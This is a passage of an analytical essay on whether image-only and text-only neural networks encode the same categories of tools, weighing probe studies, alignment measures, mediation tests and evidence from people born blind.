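The agreement between models has a similar weakness. For each pair of encoders, Oneata and colleagues correlated the scores across attributes, and found that attributes that are easy to recover from images tend to be easy to recover from text. The correlation between DINOv2 and Gemma was 0.88, which they take as a sign of convergence. But the untrained encoder's scores correlated 0.73 with Gemma's and 0.72 with DINOv2's. Some attributes are easy for almost any encoder to recover, perhaps because many objects have them or because those objects look alike.

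The standard formula for partial correlation removes what the untrained encoder's scores can predict:

(0.88 − 0.72 × 0.73) / √((1 − 0.72²) × (1 − 0.73²)) ≈ 0.75

Most of the correlation remains, so training gave the image model and the text model similar strengths and weaknesses beyond those of an untrained image network. This correction probably removes too little, because an untrained image network is an imperfect measure of how easy an attribute is. For example, it doesn't capture that animals are easy for trained models of either kind to recognise.

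Even a correlation of 1 would not show that the two models agree about particular objects, because their probes could score equally on "used for cutting" even if one recognised scissors and saws and the other recognised razors and axes. For example, in a small random sample of predictions for "is dangerous", Swin-V2's probe missed the razor but flagged the corkscrew, and Gemma's did the opposite. A corkscrew looks more dangerous than many razors. These are only two objects, but they fit the idea that an image model's predictions of danger depend on points and spikes, and a text model's on what people write about injuries.

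The setting in an image also affects probe results. Swin-V2's probe for "has 4 legs" gave a positive result for tablecloths, which Oneata and colleagues attribute to the tables underneath. A probe for "used for cooking" could similarly succeed by detecting stoves.

GPT-4o supplied the labels, which adds a further doubt. If its errors favour the text models, DINOv2's performance is more impressive. But GPT-4o may also have labelled objects partly by class, for example by treating nearly every hand tool as "used for construction". Such labels would be easier to predict from both channels, so both would appear to carry more information about function than they do.

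### Experiments on tools

*Flexible Tool Selection through Low-dimensional Attribute Alignment of Vision and Language* (Hao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a few shared attributes are enough to match pictures of tools to written tasks. In one example, someone has spilled coffee grounds and has no broom. The candidates include a hammer, tongs and a paintbrush, and the paintbrush is the best choice.

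Thirty people rated each of 115 tools from 1 to 7 on 13 attributes. An image network learned to predict these ratings from pictures, and a language model learned to predict them from descriptions of tasks. For a new task, the system chose the tool whose predicted ratings were closest to those predicted from the task description. With ten candidates, it chose correctly 74 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a method that matched tools by name. GPT-4o scored 73 percent, but a one-point difference on only 100 test tasks is too small to show that either system is better.

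Six of the 13 attributes are physical, including elongation, hardness and spikiness. Four concern handling, such as how easy the tool is to grasp and how much force it needs, and three are emotional, such as how threatening it seems. None is a purpose such as cutting or sweeping. When Hao and colleagues removed attributes to test their importance, graspability, involvement of the hand and elongation mattered most. A system that compares pictures and tasks only on the 13 attributes can choose the right tool about three times in four, so success at matching tools to tasks is weak evidence that a model represents purpose itself.

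The experiment is also not evidence of independent convergence, because both networks learned from the same human ratings, and the language model Gemini had access to those ratings when it wrote the task descriptions. Every picture and description was labelled with the ratings of its tool, and the test pictures showed the same 115 kinds of tool as the training pictures. The image network could therefore learn to recognise a broom and then return the ratings for brooms.

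Research on people helps explain why the sources of agreement are so hard to separate. *Neural and behavioral similarity-driven tuning curves for manipulable objects* studies these objects partly because each comes with several kinds of information: its function, the movements it requires, structural features such as a handle, and the places where people use it. In most tools these are related. A hammer has a long handle because people swing it, and people keep it in a workshop because that is where they hit nails.

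Almeida, Fracasso and colleagues (2023), in *Neural and behavioral signatures of the multidimensionality of manipulable object processing*, derived a set of dimensions from people's judgments of manipulable objects. Other people could label the dimensions consistently and use them to sort objects, and the dimensions predicted brain responses to the objects. Human knowledge of tools therefore doesn't seem to be organised around purpose alone. Probing text and image models for each dimension separately would be more informative than one overall score, because it would show which dimensions the models share.

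Some evidence suggests that appearance and use are more closely linked in hand-held objects than in others. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (2026) measures how far people's drawings of a thing fall into a few recognisable types. Drawings were more coherent for objects that people can handle. This makes tools good candidates for redundant encoding, because a standard appearance is easy to learn from photographs, but they are less useful for showing that models share a representation of purpose, because shape is an especially good substitute for purpose in these objects.

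Work on affordances, the actions an object makes possible, also suggests that image models learn about use mainly through shape. *Probing and Bridging Geometry-Interaction Cues for Affordance Reasoning in Vision Foundation Models* (2026) tests how accurately vision models mark the part of an object that supports an action, such as the handle for holding. Models that represent three-dimensional geometry better were more accurate, and adding information about depth or the direction of surfaces strengthened the relationship. The paper also finds that some vision models encode how people interact with objects, so geometry isn't the only source of information about use. It does not compare image-only models with text-only ones, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done so for affordances.

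### Hints from models that learn from both channels

Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared seven language models with versions further trained on images. The two versions of each model arranged concepts in a hierarchy almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.95 between their similarity tables. If pictures contained a lot of category information that text lacks, training on them should have rearranged the models' categories. Even so, most of the image-trained versions were better at text questions that required knowing, for example, that a dog is an animal.

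This could be because text already contains most of what pictures reveal about broad classes, or because the extra training was too short or too gentle to change a finished model much. The hierarchy records which things are kinds of other things, so it is a better test of whether a model classes a saw as a tool than of whether it groups saws with scissors.

*Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) provides a rare comparison of objects with animals. For each of more than 100 concepts, the method takes a jointly trained model's vector for the word and generates an image whose vector in the same layer points in the same direction. Without a hint about the category, the images were reliably recognisable only for animals, not for the ten concrete objects or for famous people, cities or sports.

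Animals may simply be easier to generate, and according to the paper, a failed image doesn't prove that the word and the picture are unaligned. But the result is a reason to report animals and artifacts separately, because an average over both could hide a large difference.

### What text-only models miss about action

Knowing what a tool is for usually involves some knowledge of how people move when they use it. Text could be a poor source of this knowledge, because people rarely describe movements that every reader can already make. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*. They asked language models to rate about 4,400 words and compared the ratings with those people had already given on the same scales.

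The models matched people well on qualities such as emotion, less well on the senses, and worst on movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), concluded that "learning from language alone yields impoverished sensorimotor knowledge". Models also trained on images came closer to people on vision-related scales. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate what language contributes to a concept from what seeing and doing contribute.

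The movement scales measure how much a person uses the hand and arm, the foot and leg, or another part of the body when dealing with an object. Artifacts with different uses, such as scissors and a hairbrush, could therefore score the same, as they could on the THINGSplus ratings of grip. A language model could do badly on these scales and still encode that scissors are for cutting, which people often write about.

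The method may also explain part of the weakness. Xu and colleagues asked models for numbers, and a model may represent something without being able to put a number on it. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later experiment in which training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its performance on this kind of task. That training may have taught the model new things, but it may also have taught it how people use the scale.

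Probes avoid the problem of asking a model directly. Oneata and colleagues also trained probes to predict the Binder ratings, several of which concern movement. The table shows the typical error on a seven-point scale, so lower numbers are better. "Practice" refers to people's own experience of using the object.

| Rating | Gemma (text) | DINOv2 (images) | SigLIP (images with captions) |
|---|---|---|---|
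| Arm and hand movements | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Leg and foot movements | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Practice | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

On this evidence, a text-only model contains at least as much information about arm movements as an image-only one. Xu and colleagues' finding therefore doesn't show that text is a worse source of information about action, because still photographs seem to be no better. Only 155 objects had ratings, though, and they were of all kinds, so much of the probes' success could come from separating things that people hold from things that they don't. It would be useful to test the probes on tools alone.

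### People born blind

People blind from birth know what knives and hammers are for. Peelen, Bracci and colleagues (2013), in *Tool selectivity in left occipitotemporal cortex develops without vision*, scanned the brains of such people as they listened to the names of tools, animals and large objects. In sighted people, an area towards the back of the left side of the brain responds more to pictures of tools than to pictures of other things. In the blind participants, the same area responded more to the names of tools than to the other names.

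The brain can therefore come to treat tools as a distinct group without visual input. The area's preference for tools cannot be only a response to repeatedly seeing their typical appearance, such as long, thin outlines.

Blind people learn about tools through touch as well as language, so they are not a close human equivalent of a text-only model. Someone who picks up a knife learns its outline, its weight, what its handle is made of and that it has an edge. Touch conveys almost everything about shape that a photograph does, and it also conveys movement. Sighted people also tell blind people what things are for and what they look like. The participants in the study heard words, so the response could reflect knowledge acquired through language, touch or both. Some of the area's organisation might also be present before any experience of tools.

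This is a weak test of redundancy. Blindness removes sight but leaves touch and language, so the result shows that those two channels together are enough to set tools apart, but not that either would be enough alone. Chen and colleagues' study of hearing people and people deaf from early in life doesn't fill this gap, because the deaf participants used sign language and so still had a full channel of language.

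The comparison is also too coarse to show whether the same area groups scalpels with pizza wheels. A preference for tools over animals and large objects could arise because people hold tools in their hands.

### Purpose, or shape, material and setting

So far, the evidence favours shared shape, material and setting over shared purpose as the explanation for agreement about tools. Geometry predicts how well vision models locate the usable parts of objects, and matching tools to tasks depends largely on elongation and grip. Image models also make errors consistent with relying on appearance and surroundings, as with the tablecloth. Chen and colleagues give examples of object pairs that each of their image models represents as especially similar, and MoCo, the one trained without labels or captions, relied mainly on low-level visual features.

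The best evidence that image models encode purpose is that probes recover an object's function from DINOv2 nearly as well as from text models. This supports redundant encoding in the sense that function can be recovered from either kind of model, since a photograph that shows a sharp edge carries information about cutting. But DINOv2 may still group cutting tools together only because they look alike.

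For many tools, shape and purpose are also hard to separate. Scalpels and pizza wheels have different outlines, but both cut with a thin metal edge, and an image model could pair them by that edge alone. Matching objects by silhouette, as in the earlier set of test objects, controls for the outline but not for the edge.

Separating the edge from the purpose requires objects that have one without the other. A wire cheese slicer cuts without a blade, while a paint scraper has a thin metal edge but isn't mainly for cutting. A researcher could use ordinary knives, scissors and saws to train two probes for "made for cutting", one on DINOv2 and one on Gemma, and then apply them to several dozen such exceptions, photographed on plain backgrounds. If DINOv2's probe classifies the scraper as made for cutting but not the cheese slicer, and Gemma's does the reverse, their agreement about ordinary knives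 came from the edge.

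## What agreement or disagreement would establish

Suppose that in the experiment with the cheese slicer and the paint scraper, the probes on DINOv2 and Gemma both classified the slicer as made for cutting and the scraper as not. This would be good evidence that an image model and a text model each encode purpose, and not just the sharp edge that usually goes with it. It wouldn't show that "made for cutting" is a natural latent, or that a learner trained without human photographs and sentences would have any use for the category.

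### Five conclusions, from weakest to strongest

| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | Closest results so far |
|---|---|---|
| A learner can recover the category from each channel alone | Probes that succeed on new kinds of object, using separately trained models | Oneata and colleagues' probes for function |
| The two models agree in similarity structure | A score well above chance, compared with the same-modality ceiling | Many comparisons, mostly finding coarse agreement |
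| The agreement tracks purpose | Agreement on objects whose shape, material and setting don't give away their purpose | None known for separately trained models |
| The category is a natural latent | Recovery from each channel, and independence of the channels given the category | None known for artifacts |
| A learner without human-made data would form the category | A learner whose data nobody framed, selected or named | None known |

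The weaker conclusions are not strictly ordered, because two models can both encode purpose and still align poorly, or align perfectly while encoding only shape. Probes and alignment scores can't support any of the stronger conclusions when they are used in the ordinary way, on mixed pictures with no control for shape.

Two models' similarity structures can agree in stronger or weaker senses. Shi and colleagues rank measures of agreement by strength, where one measure is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it also passes the other. If two models have exactly the same distances, they must also put those distances in the same order, and if the order is the same, every object must have the same nearest neighbours in both. The reverse isn't true. Scissors and saws could be the nearest things to a knife in both models, while a knife is closer to a saw than a cup is to a bowl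 in only one of them.

The word "local" can also be misleading. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods, but *Back into Plato's Cave* objects that comparing ten neighbours among about a thousand pictures is still a coarse measure. On this view, the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that didn't both reflect the same coarse overlap.

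Alignment doesn't test mediation, which concerns what still connects a picture and a description of the same object once the category is known. If two models each encode only whether an object is a knife, their similarity tables match perfectly whether or not serrated blades tend to go with the word "bread", because neither model encodes serration or the word.

If both models keep those details, and serrated blades do go with "bread", the models will partly agree about which knives are alike, and their alignment will rise. But this extra agreement is evidence that "knife" is not a perfect mediator, because if it were, a researcher could shuffle the descriptions among the knives without lowering the alignment on average.

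*Back into Plato's Cave* comes closest to such a test, since it finds agreement between image and text models within single ImageNet classes. Taken at face value, this means the agreement doesn't depend on the class label. But Gemini wrote the descriptions from the photographs, which could produce this agreement by itself.

### A test of mediation

A proper test would measure whether a description of a particular knife predicts details of its photograph better than the word "knife" does. A researcher could collect photographs of several thousand knives and ask each owner to describe their knife without seeing the photograph. Other people would record details of the photographs, such as whether the blade is serrated, without reading the descriptions. The researcher would then train one predictor of these details on the category alone, and another on the category and a text model's representation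 of the description.

With C for the category, T for the text and D for the detail, the improvement on new knives estimates

I(T; D | C) = H(D | C) − H(D | C, T)

If the category mediates between objects and their descriptions, a description gives no information about any detail of an object beyond what the category gives. Suppose 300 of 1,000 knives are serrated, and the descriptions mention bread for 200 of the serrated knives and 20 of the others. Someone who knows only that an object is a knife has 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether it is serrated. Checking the description for the word "bread" reduces this to 0.53 bits on average, so the text gives 0.35 bits of information about the blade beyond what the category gives.

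With two channels, Wentworth and Lorell's mediation error is the information the channels still share once the latent variable is known. Among these knives it must be at least 0.35 bits, and handles and backgrounds could add more. In their worked example, which uses the median of a batch of coin flips, the errors total only about 0.12 bits. An estimate of zero would be harder to interpret, because a weak text model can miss a connection that exists.

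If "knife" fails the test, the researcher can add the type of knife, then the material and the setting, until the description no longer improves the prediction. The resulting variable would roughly mediate between the photograph and the description, but it might not be redundant, because a photograph may not reveal the grade of steel.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that mediates between two observations determines every variable that is redundant across them. If "knife" is redundant across a picture and a description but doesn't mediate between them, translation works in only one direction. A learner with a variable that explains everything the picture and the description share can work out from it whether the object is a knife, but a learner that has only "knife" can't work out whether it is a bread knife, even if the picture and the description both show that it is.

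The theorem also assumes that both learners make the same predictions about the same observations. A text-only model and an image-only model don't meet this assumption because they have different observations. Even if "knife" passed the test, the guarantee would apply to two learners that had each learned from both pictures and text, not to the models usually compared.

Earlier work in machine learning made a similar pair of assumptions. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) classified web pages using the words on each page and, separately, the words in links pointing to it. They assumed that either view is enough to determine the label, which corresponds to redundancy. For one of their main results, they also assumed that the views are independent given the label, which corresponds to mediation. They found this somewhat plausible because different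 people write the page and the link.

They then pointed out that their theorem makes independence look much less plausible, because independence would imply so much. If both assumptions hold, the only ways to divide the examples consistently in both views are the true label, its reverse, and no division at all, so unlabelled pairs alone would almost be enough to identify the category.

Real knives are probably different. If photographs of bread knives occur only with descriptions of bread knives, then pictures and text would support the category "bread knife" as consistently as they support "knife", and the pairing would give no reason to prefer "knife".

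### How crosstalk weakens a positive result

Even for the weaker conclusions, the value of agreement depends on how likely it would have been anyway. Let R be the claim that text and photographs would each reveal the category without influencing each other, and A the observation that the models agree. If R is as likely as not beforehand, then

P(R | A) = P(A | R) / [P(A | R) + P(A | not R)]

Suppose agreement has a probability of 0.9 if R is true. Suppose it has a probability of 0.7 if R is false, because nouns selected the photographs or because both models respond to outline. Observing agreement then raises the probability of R from 50 to only 56 percent. If controls for crosstalk and shape change these figures to 0.8 and 0.2, the same observation raises it to 80 percent. (The numbers are illustrative. The 0.9 falls to 0.8 because controls usually remove some real information too.)

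Ten independent ordinary agreements would raise the probability to about 93 percent, roughly the same as two independent agreements with controls (94 percent). But ten image models trained on pictures that people chose by noun are not independent. If the nouns caused one model to agree with the text model, they probably caused the others to agree as well, so the tenth result adds almost nothing to the first.

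Text and photographs are different materials, but that alone doesn't make agreement between them strong evidence. Stegenga and Menon (2017) explain the general reason in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*. Two results that each support a hypothesis are certain to support it more strongly together than separately if they are probabilistically independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Evidence can come from different substances, instruments or theories without meeting that condition.

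Their example is the mesosome, a structure that biologists of the 1950s and 1960s believed they had found inside bacteria. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, after preserving the cells in several ways. Biochemists purified it and ran tests on it in several species. Most scientists now think the methods produced mesosomes, partly because newer ways of preserving bacteria gave different results. A similar mistake about tools would be to count MAE, DINOv2 and a ResNet as three independent pieces of evidence when ImageNet influenced all of them.

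Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, favors judging the diversity of evidence by whether it eliminates rival explanations, and argues that probabilistic independence doesn't capture what makes diversity useful. His account gives a practical way to choose the next experiment. Testing another model trained on ImageNet would eliminate very little, but testing one trained on a child's head-camera video could eliminate the explanation that models agree because people selected the training pictures by name.

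With the uncontrolled figures, disagreement is more informative than agreement. Disagreement has a probability of 0.1 if R is true and 0.3 if R is false, so observing it lowers the probability of R from 50 to 25 percent. This assumes that the test nearly always detects agreement when R is true. If poor captions cut the chance of agreement to 0.5 when R is true and 0.4 when it is false, disagreement lowers the probability of R only to 45 percent.

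### What could explain a negative result

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| The captions leave out too much | Agreement rises with fuller descriptions, or with several people's descriptions of each object |
| The models are too weak | People can tell the purpose from the same input, and a stronger model trained on similar data can too |
| The measure is too fine | Agreement returns with larger neighbourhoods, and two models of the same modality also struggle at the original scale |
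| The measure is too coarse | Probes recover purpose from both models, and agreement appears when the comparison covers only tools |
| The category is present in one channel only | Recovery from the other channel stays at chance, whatever the inputs and models |

Only the last explanation counts against redundant encoding. The others are faults in the test, and a researcher should rule them out before drawing a conclusion about the category.

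A researcher can lengthen the captions until agreement stops rising. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al.) attributes the remaining gap to how the models organise information. It also proposes a stricter test, in which one system describes a photograph in words and another rebuilds the picture from that description alone. People could then judge whether a tool in the rebuilt picture would still do its job.

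Two models can score low on a similarity measure such as CKA even when they have learned the same relations. Shi and colleagues prove this for a simplified setting in which two models are trained with different contrastive objectives. With enough data, both models put all distances in the same order, so every object has the same neighbours in both. But they stretch the distances differently, so CKA stays below 1 even with unlimited data. In a simple linear network, different random starting values can have a similar effect. Ordinary trained networks contradicted several of the predictions, so the proofs show that the effect can occur but not how large it is in practice. Training each model twice would show how much disagreement comes from training alone.

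Unequal numbers of pictures and captions can also lower an agreement score. *Back into Plato's Cave* tested sets with up to 12 generated pictures for each caption, or 11 generated captions for each picture. With several pictures per caption, a picture's nearest neighbour is often another picture with the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbour must be a caption for something else. The nearest-neighbour score fell as the researchers added examples, even though the models stayed the same. Someone who compares a dozen photographs of each tool with one sentence about it should therefore average the photographs first.

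Weak models and missing information are the hardest causes to tell apart, because a probe fails in both cases. Asking people to judge the same photographs helps, but people bring knowledge from elsewhere. A viewer who recognises a corkscrew knows what it is for because somebody told her or because she has opened a bottle. Her success shows that she can identify the object from the photograph, but not that photographs could have taught her its purpose. Obsolete tools from unfamiliar trades would make a better test, because viewers would have to work out the purpose from the picture.

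Some categories can be found only in text or only in images. A hire car usually looks like any other car of the same model, so people can identify it from a written description but not from most photographs. Conversely, a family of handle shapes may be obvious in photographs but have no name, and few people may ever have described it. If image and text models agree on "knife" but not on "hire car", a researcher learns which artifact categories are redundantly encoded, and the disagreement doesn't mean that none are.

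### Three readings of partial agreement

Even a well-run test will probably find partial agreement, and there are three main views of what it means.

Huh and colleagues claim that all good models represent the world in much the same way, and that this shared representation is a statistical model of reality. They call the first claim the "Anna Karenina scenario", after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike. They argue that each additional task rules out some representations, so only a few allow a model to do many tasks well, and a larger model is more likely to find one of them. For example, fewer representations would work for a model that has to predict how people hold knives, where they keep them and what the knives damage than for one that only has to recognise a blade.

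On this reading, partial agreement is a stage on the way to closer agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between their top score of 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference. They also limit their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks, so a model that only sorts cutlery in a factory could fail to converge without contradicting the claim.

**Overlapping perceptual worlds.** *Back into Plato's Cave* borrows the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea of an *Umwelt*, the perceptual world particular to each organism, such as a tick's world of thermal gradients or a bat's world of echoes. The best evidence for applying this idea to models is that fine structure is stable within each modality. Six language models arranged the items within a class almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across families, and image models also agreed closely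 with one another. If only noise or immaturity caused the disagreement between modalities, models of the same modality should disagree about fine structure too. Smaller experiments comparing text with video and with sound also found coarse agreement that fades at finer scales.

Critics of universal representations accept that models converge but attribute this to the human origin of the data. People photographed subjects that interested them, using cameras built to record what human eyes can see, and wrote text mostly about the same subjects. Two models trained on these records should agree, and their agreement is evidence about human life at human scale. A model trained on protein structures or galaxy surveys might organise its data in ways that image and text models do not. Usama and Chang reach a similar conclusion about language models, whose remaining similarity they call "the residue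 of shared architecture and shared data statistics".

No version of these readings includes specific predictions about tools, so the entries below are inferences from the general arguments.

| Change to the test | Convergence on reality | Overlapping perceptual worlds | Convergence on human records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger models and richer inputs | Agreement about purpose keeps rising | Both models recognise tools, but keep grouping them differently | Agreement rises only as far as the records overlap |
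| Pictures that nobody framed or chose by name | Agreement about purpose mostly survives | Broad agreement survives, and so does the fine disagreement | Agreement about purpose falls |
| A robot that learns by handling objects, without pictures or text | Its tool categories come to match those of the other models | It has a third arrangement, which partly overlaps with the others | It forms human tool categories only if its tasks or training records reflect human uses |

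For close neighbours, current results best fit the explanation of overlapping perceptual worlds, since fine-grained disagreement has persisted despite better captions and stronger language models. The results are much less useful for deciding whether agreement comes from reality or from human records, because no study appears to have compared text and image models using pictures that people did not select.

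The human-records reading is also a weaker objection for artifacts. Human activity might distort a record of galaxies, but it is what makes something a knife. Cutlery drawers, the habit of passing a knife handle first and the range of blades a factory makes are all part of the world, and a model that left them out would be less accurate. If text and image models converge on how people make and use knives, they have converged on real facts about the category.

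This reply counters the complaint that the agreement is "only" about people. It doesn't remove the problem of crosstalk, because the records also contain patterns that are not part of the practice, such as those in staged stock photographs. It also doesn't justify extending a result about knives to categories such as "star", which don't depend on human purposes.

Agreement between image and text models gives the least support to the strongest conclusion, that a learner without human-made data would form the category. People make knives, so an experimenter can at most remove their influence on how the data is recorded. An unattended camera in a workshop would come fairly close, although someone would still have to decide where to put it. A model trained on such footage might learn to group saws with chisels because people use both on wood. That would show that a learner can form the category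 by observing human life, without reading about it, but not that a learner with no interest in wood would form it.
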